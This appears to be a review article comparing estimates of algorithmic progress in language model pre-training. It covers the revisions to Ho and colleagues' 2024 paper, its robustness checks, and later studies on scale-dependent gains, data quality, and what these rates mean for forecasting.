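"Algorithmic progress in language models" compares 15 versions of the formula, called models 1 to 15. They differ mainly in whether progress affects parameters, data or both, and in which coefficients can vary between benchmarks. The researchers fitted each version with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large coefficients, which makes 90 specifications. They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means they fitted a specification to every language model except one, predicted the loss of the missing one, and repeated this for each language model in turn.

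They preferred model 7, which has separate values of A and B for each benchmark but the same exponents and yearly rates for all three. Its mean squared error in the preprint was 0.0486, compared with 0.0485 for model 10, which also has separate yearly rates for each benchmark. They chose model 7 because it was practically as accurate, had fewer coefficients and gave a single rate of progress.

That choice was sensible in the preprint, but the revised data support it less well. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues give errors of about 0.048 for model 7 and 0.042 for model 10, and still describe the two as performing essentially equally well. When each model uses its best penalty strength, ten of the other 14 now predict better than model 7, though mostly by small margins. The evidence for some kind of progress over time is stronger, since the same formula without the yearly terms has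 an error of about 0.063.

The paper also tests a version that replaces parameters and data with total compute, which gives doubling times of only one to five months. The paper rejects this version because it treats every split of compute between parameters and data as equally good. This would mean that a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens performs as well as one with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens.

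### Two sets of results

The table gives doubling times in months, with 95% intervals in brackets for the two main estimates.

| Estimate | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Model 7 | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several versions of the formula pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |
| Model 7, adjusted for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Model 7, with E estimated | 8.8 | 5.4 |
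| Model 7, allowing for similar models within a paper | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Model 7, counting repeated training text | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Direct comparison with reference models | 14.9, 5.9, 6.9 | 11.7, 16.6 |

Both abstracts give a doubling time of about eight months, but their intervals aren't comparable. The preprint's 5 to 14 months, which Epoch AI still gives in its online summary, is the 95% interval for model 7. The NeurIPS abstract's 2 to 22 months is the 90% interval for the pooled estimate. The main text of the NeurIPS version gives this interval as 1.7 to 22.5 months but labels it 95%. That is evidently a mistake, because an appendix gives a wider 95% interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months. The revised 90% interval for model 7 is 3.3 to 11.3 months.

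The authors explain the revision in an appendix to the NeurIPS version. They rechecked their data and corrected mistakes, which they don't list. They also changed how they pooled the estimates. The preprint combined the ten specifications with the lowest errors, but these came from only five versions of the formula, some appearing several times with different penalty strengths. The revised estimate uses each version once, at its best penalty strength, so it better reflects how much the answer depends on the choice of formula.

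As Ho and colleagues note, the corrections changed the results by less than the uncertainty they had already reported, but the change in model 7 still matters to anyone who wants a single growth rate for a forecast like biological anchors. Its doubling time fell from 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year (0.43 orders of magnitude), to 6.1 months, a 3.9-fold gain (0.59). Most of the difference comes from β_data, which fell from 0.040 to 0.030, while β_year rose only from 0.036 to 0.038. Improvement over time is almost the same in the corrected fit, but larger datasets help less, so it takes more extra data to match a year of progress.

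### Testing the estimate

Perplexity depends partly on how a model divides text into tokens. To allow for this, the authors added a term for vocabulary size. This changed the preprint's estimate only from 8.4 to 8.0 months, because most models tested on the same benchmark had similar vocabularies. The switch from whole words to pieces of words, around the time of the first GPT model, may be a larger problem. In one older network, this change alone cut perplexity by about 30%. The paper estimates that a year of algorithmic progress cuts it by about 10%, so the switch could look like three years of progress. The authors accept that it may exaggerate their result.

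Newer models can also read more of the preceding text before predicting the next token. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, from a rough calculation, that the yearly reduction in loss from this longer context was 10% to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. The paper does not adjust for this effect. Whether it should is partly a matter of definition, because better algorithms did much to make long contexts practical.

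Estimating E as part of the formula gave 8.8 months, close to the main result, but the fitted value of E was zero for WikiText-103 and slightly below zero for WikiText-2. Real text can't have a minimum loss below zero, and with E near zero, the formula is in effect the original one. The test therefore doesn't show how a realistic value of E would affect the result.

The result is more sensitive to how the authors count training data. Some older models were trained on the same small dataset hundreds of times. The main analysis counts each dataset once. Counting every repetition shortens the preprint's doubling time to 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9, but this calculation leaves out models with an unknown number of repetitions. When the authors kept those models and assumed that each was trained on its data once, the interval in the NeurIPS version was −7.3 to 20.2 months. A negative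 doubling time means that methods got worse, so this calculation showed no statistically significant progress. The authors distrust it because repeating data helps less each time. When they allowed for that, the estimate returned to 5.8 months.

Some of the models had trained on the benchmark's test text, which could make them look better than they were. The NeurIPS version refits the formula to the roughly 85% of models that had trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text. The resulting estimate is 5.7 months, so leaked test text probably explains little of the result.

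They also made the direct comparison that Erdil and Besiroglu had criticised, measuring how quickly the compute needed to match a particular model fell. In the preprint, the halving times were 14.9 months for Nvidia's Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for DeepMind's Gopher, compared with the main estimate of 8.4. The NeurIPS version has only two comparisons, 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 for a model called ALiBi. Both are above model 7's 90% interval but within the pooled one. These comparisons use only a handful of models and depend on the chosen target, so they can't overturn the main estimate, but they are some evidence for the slower end of the pooled range over the revised 6.1 months.

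## What the 2024 paper found and how it has held up

Extrapolating from a doubling time of about eight months, Ho and colleagues estimate that better pre-training algorithms helped language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude. The million-fold figure is loose, since doubling every six months, the rate they cite, gives about 260,000-fold growth over nine years.

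The 22,000-fold gain is based on the pooled doubling time of 7.5 months, and it depends heavily on that number. Over the same nine years, the preprint's main estimate of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, and the NeurIPS version's 6.1 months gives about 210,000-fold. The last two totals differ almost thirtyfold, although the share of growth due to algorithms moves only from 39% to 47%.

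The authors warned against taking the total literally. Their data include no gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. They would hardly expect one, because early language models used too little training compute for a later model to match them with 10,000 times less. This also means nobody has checked the extrapolation. The authors add that they have no compelling evidence that a developer could match a much larger model by applying every modern method to a tiny one.

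### Dividing the credit

The paper also divides the credit between compute and algorithms using Shapley values, a method from game theory. The benefit of better algorithms depends on how much compute the model already has, so the method averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would cut it to 40, better algorithms alone would cut it to 80, and both together would cut it to 30. Compute contributes 60 points if added first and 50 if added second, an average of 55. Algorithms contribute 20 points if added first and 10 if added second, an average of 15. Compute therefore gets 55 of the 70 points, or 79% of the credit.

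By this method, scaling accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%. These ranges reflect variation across 12 pairs of models, not uncertainty about any one pair. In the preprint, algorithms account for about 19% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, to GPT-3. In the NeurIPS version, the figure is about 24%. In both versions, algorithms account for only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3.

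Ho and colleagues think the share fell because compute grew faster once companies began scaling up language models around 2018, not necessarily because innovation slowed. They compared doubling times before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found faster progress after every cutoff, though usually only slightly. Their data could not have revealed a modest speedup or slowdown.

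The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. It lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. To estimate its value, the researchers added a factor to their formula that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same proportion. That proportion was only about 5%, but loss falls so slowly with compute in their fit that getting the same reduction from more training compute would require several times as much. They estimated this multiple, called the compute-equivalent gain, at 7.2 in the preprint (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) and 9.6 in the NeurIPS version (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). Either figure amounts to nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

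"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" also estimates the value of Chinchilla scaling, the finding by Hoffmann's team that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. In the preprint, the gain is equivalent to 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4 times for one the size of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. The NeurIPS version lowers these figures to 1.25 and 1.6. Epoch's online summary still puts the value at 8 to 16 months of progress, but the revised gains are worth about two to five months.

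### Gains that grow with scale

The 2024 paper's formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with training experiments. Neil Thompson co-wrote both papers.

They first took a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements since the LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total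 to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. As they grew, modern transformers and ones without the refinements made since 2017 improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests those refinements save a roughly fixed proportion of compute.

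Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to replacing the LSTM with the transformer, a 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla scaling, and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they tested. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two changes account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude.

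Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) how this affects the doubling time. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with scale, the 2024 method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms during years when nobody had improved them. For the same reason, the measured rate of progress depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models gains 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs but nothing over ordinary transformers, because its advantage over those stays at about twofold.

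The experiments don't fully explain the 2024 result. Gundlach and colleagues say their total falls short of it by a factor of 6.5, but they compare 11 years of their own gains with nine years of the 2024 paper's. At the 2.83-fold annual rate they quote for that paper, 11 years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, or 28 times their total. Their LSTM runs also used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so they had to extrapolate by five orders of magnitude to estimate the gain for 2023. More careful tuning might have made large LSTMs more competitive. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% either way.

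In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) reports a similar pattern. On a model with 165 million parameters, three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. One of them, FlashAttention, speeds up training without reducing the number of operations, so the combined gain isn't purely a saving in compute. Josephson estimates from published results that the transformer's gain is 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

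The 2024 paper itself gave scale dependence as a reason to doubt the 22,000-fold figure. It also tested versions of the formula in which the scaling exponents differed or changed over time, and these predicted the data about as well as the chosen version. The data therefore can't show which account is right, but the experiments favour scale dependence. If scale dependence is right, the published doubling time describes developers whose compute was growing quickly. Someone training with 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold from algorithms in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to hardware. If growth in training compute slows, measured algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

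### Separating algorithms from compute

Algorithms and compute improved together, so a statistical fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. Whitfill shows that this could bias the estimate of algorithmic progress in either direction. The estimate is too low if the developers with the most data also had the best algorithms for their time, because the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data, and too high if developers with better algorithms used less data. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate of progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between the amount of data and the quality of algorithms was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

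Whitfill suspects an overestimate because the exponent for data is 0.04 in the preprint but about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed. The formula divides the yearly rate by this exponent, so using the experimental value makes estimated progress nine times slower. Effective data would grow by about 10% a year instead of 2.5-fold.

That calculation, which Whitfill calls a first pass, probably exaggerates the problem. The experimental exponent describes how quickly the avoidable part of the loss falls, while the 2024 fit describes the whole loss because it sets the unavoidable part to zero. Any improvement, whether from more data or the passage of time, is a smaller proportion of the whole loss than of the avoidable part. Combining the 2024 fit's yearly rate with the experimental exponent therefore makes progress look too slow. Anson Ho, one of the paper's two lead authors, still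 called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026).

One way to reduce the problem is to measure the effect of compute within families of models that share the same algorithms and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with three generations of Meta's Llama models. They first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then modelled the score as

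C = k ln F + b

where C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Within the Llama families, k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

This is twice the 2024 rate, which makes a ninefold overestimate less plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each family had only four models, and central estimates ranged from 4-fold to 20-fold a year across families, with a full range of 1 to 50. The method also assumes that a year's progress reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale, so it doesn't resolve Gundlach and colleagues' objection. Because it uses benchmarks instead of perplexity, it also includes some gains from later training that the 2024 paper left out.

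### Better data

The 2024 paper also counts better training text as algorithmic progress. It cites an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to the training data, without increasing the total amount, cut a model's perplexity on a Wikipedia benchmark from 8.27 to 5.59. At the paper's estimated rate, with perplexity falling about 10% a year, that equals almost four years of algorithmic progress. This case is extreme because the new training data resembled the test, and the authors expected the effect to distort the results for only a few of their models.

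Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have saved less than a factor of ten in total, or about 30% a year. To check this, he looks at nanochat, a small open project that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost could come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold more efficient use of the hardware and an 8-fold gain from better data. He chose these numbers to show that his account could fit, not by measuring them, and he says he has no experience training language models.

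Patel and Han measured the contribution of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model design and a public collection of training text, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of only about 15, rather than the 44 expected if the two effects multiplied. The combined reduction is 1.57-fold a year, compared with roughly 3-fold in the 2024 paper.

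This is good evidence that data mattered more than design for small models, but weaker evidence about the largest ones. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can absorb almost any text. They add that many changes to model design were valuable because they made very large training runs possible. They also measured benchmark performance, which better data may improve more than it improves perplexity. Most of the collections they tested were different selections from the same archive of web pages, so the experiment provides little evidence about newly written or AI-generated text.

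### Reasoning models and newer estimates

Improvements after pre-training, which the 2024 paper leaves out, have become far more important since 2023. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that reasoning models were as large an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Perplexity on existing text wouldn't show this gain. Leaving out these improvements makes the paper's rate too low as a measure of all progress in AI software, even if it is too high for pre-training algorithms alone.

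Estimates that use benchmarks capture more of these gains, but they also count gains from training aimed at the benchmarks. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The 60× in the title is a weighted average across capability levels. The median was 16×, and Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. A commenter on the original post thought this overestimated progress.

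Such estimates track a few models that reach the same capability with less and less compute, and a single pair of models can produce an absurd rate. Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would increase by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

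*The Price of Progress* (2025), also by Gundlach and others, found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Counting only open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and adjusting for cheaper hardware, it estimated that algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall a year. This saving is in inference, and Byrnes attributes most of it to distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. The 2024 paper also found a threefold rate, but for pre-training compute, so neither result confirms the other.

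| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute for a given perplexity | About 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly model design and Chinchilla scaling, compared with LSTMs | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Public data and model designs in small training runs | 1.57 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models, after allowing for hardware | About 3 |
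| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability score | 6 (range 1 to 50) |
| Scher | Training compute to match an existing capability | 20 (2 to 200) |
| Anson Ho | All training, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) |

The last row is Ho's best guess from February 2026, with an 80% interval, and Epoch has listed no newer estimate of the rate. Ho considers the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks several methods would be unlikely to all find rapid progress by coincidence. A simple check is to compare OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The newer model used about as much training compute but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

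Forecasters have used the 2024 rate widely. Eli Lifland, for example, lists it among the evidence in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. The rate also matters to the debate about whether AI systems that automate AI research could improve themselves faster and faster. That depends partly on how much a given increase in research effort improves the software, and some published estimates of this are based on a threefold gain a year. Using a tenfold gain instead makes accelerating improvement look more likely. But if most past gains came from using more training compute with a few scale-dependent methods, those estimates overstate the effect of research effort, and automated researchers would soon need larger training runs to keep making progress.

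Ho thinks the second consideration is stronger and now considers runaway improvement less likely, though still possible. Better data could change that, since Ho thinks improving data may depend less on scale. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could select training data by running many small tests, and that much of the past improvement seems to have come about this way.
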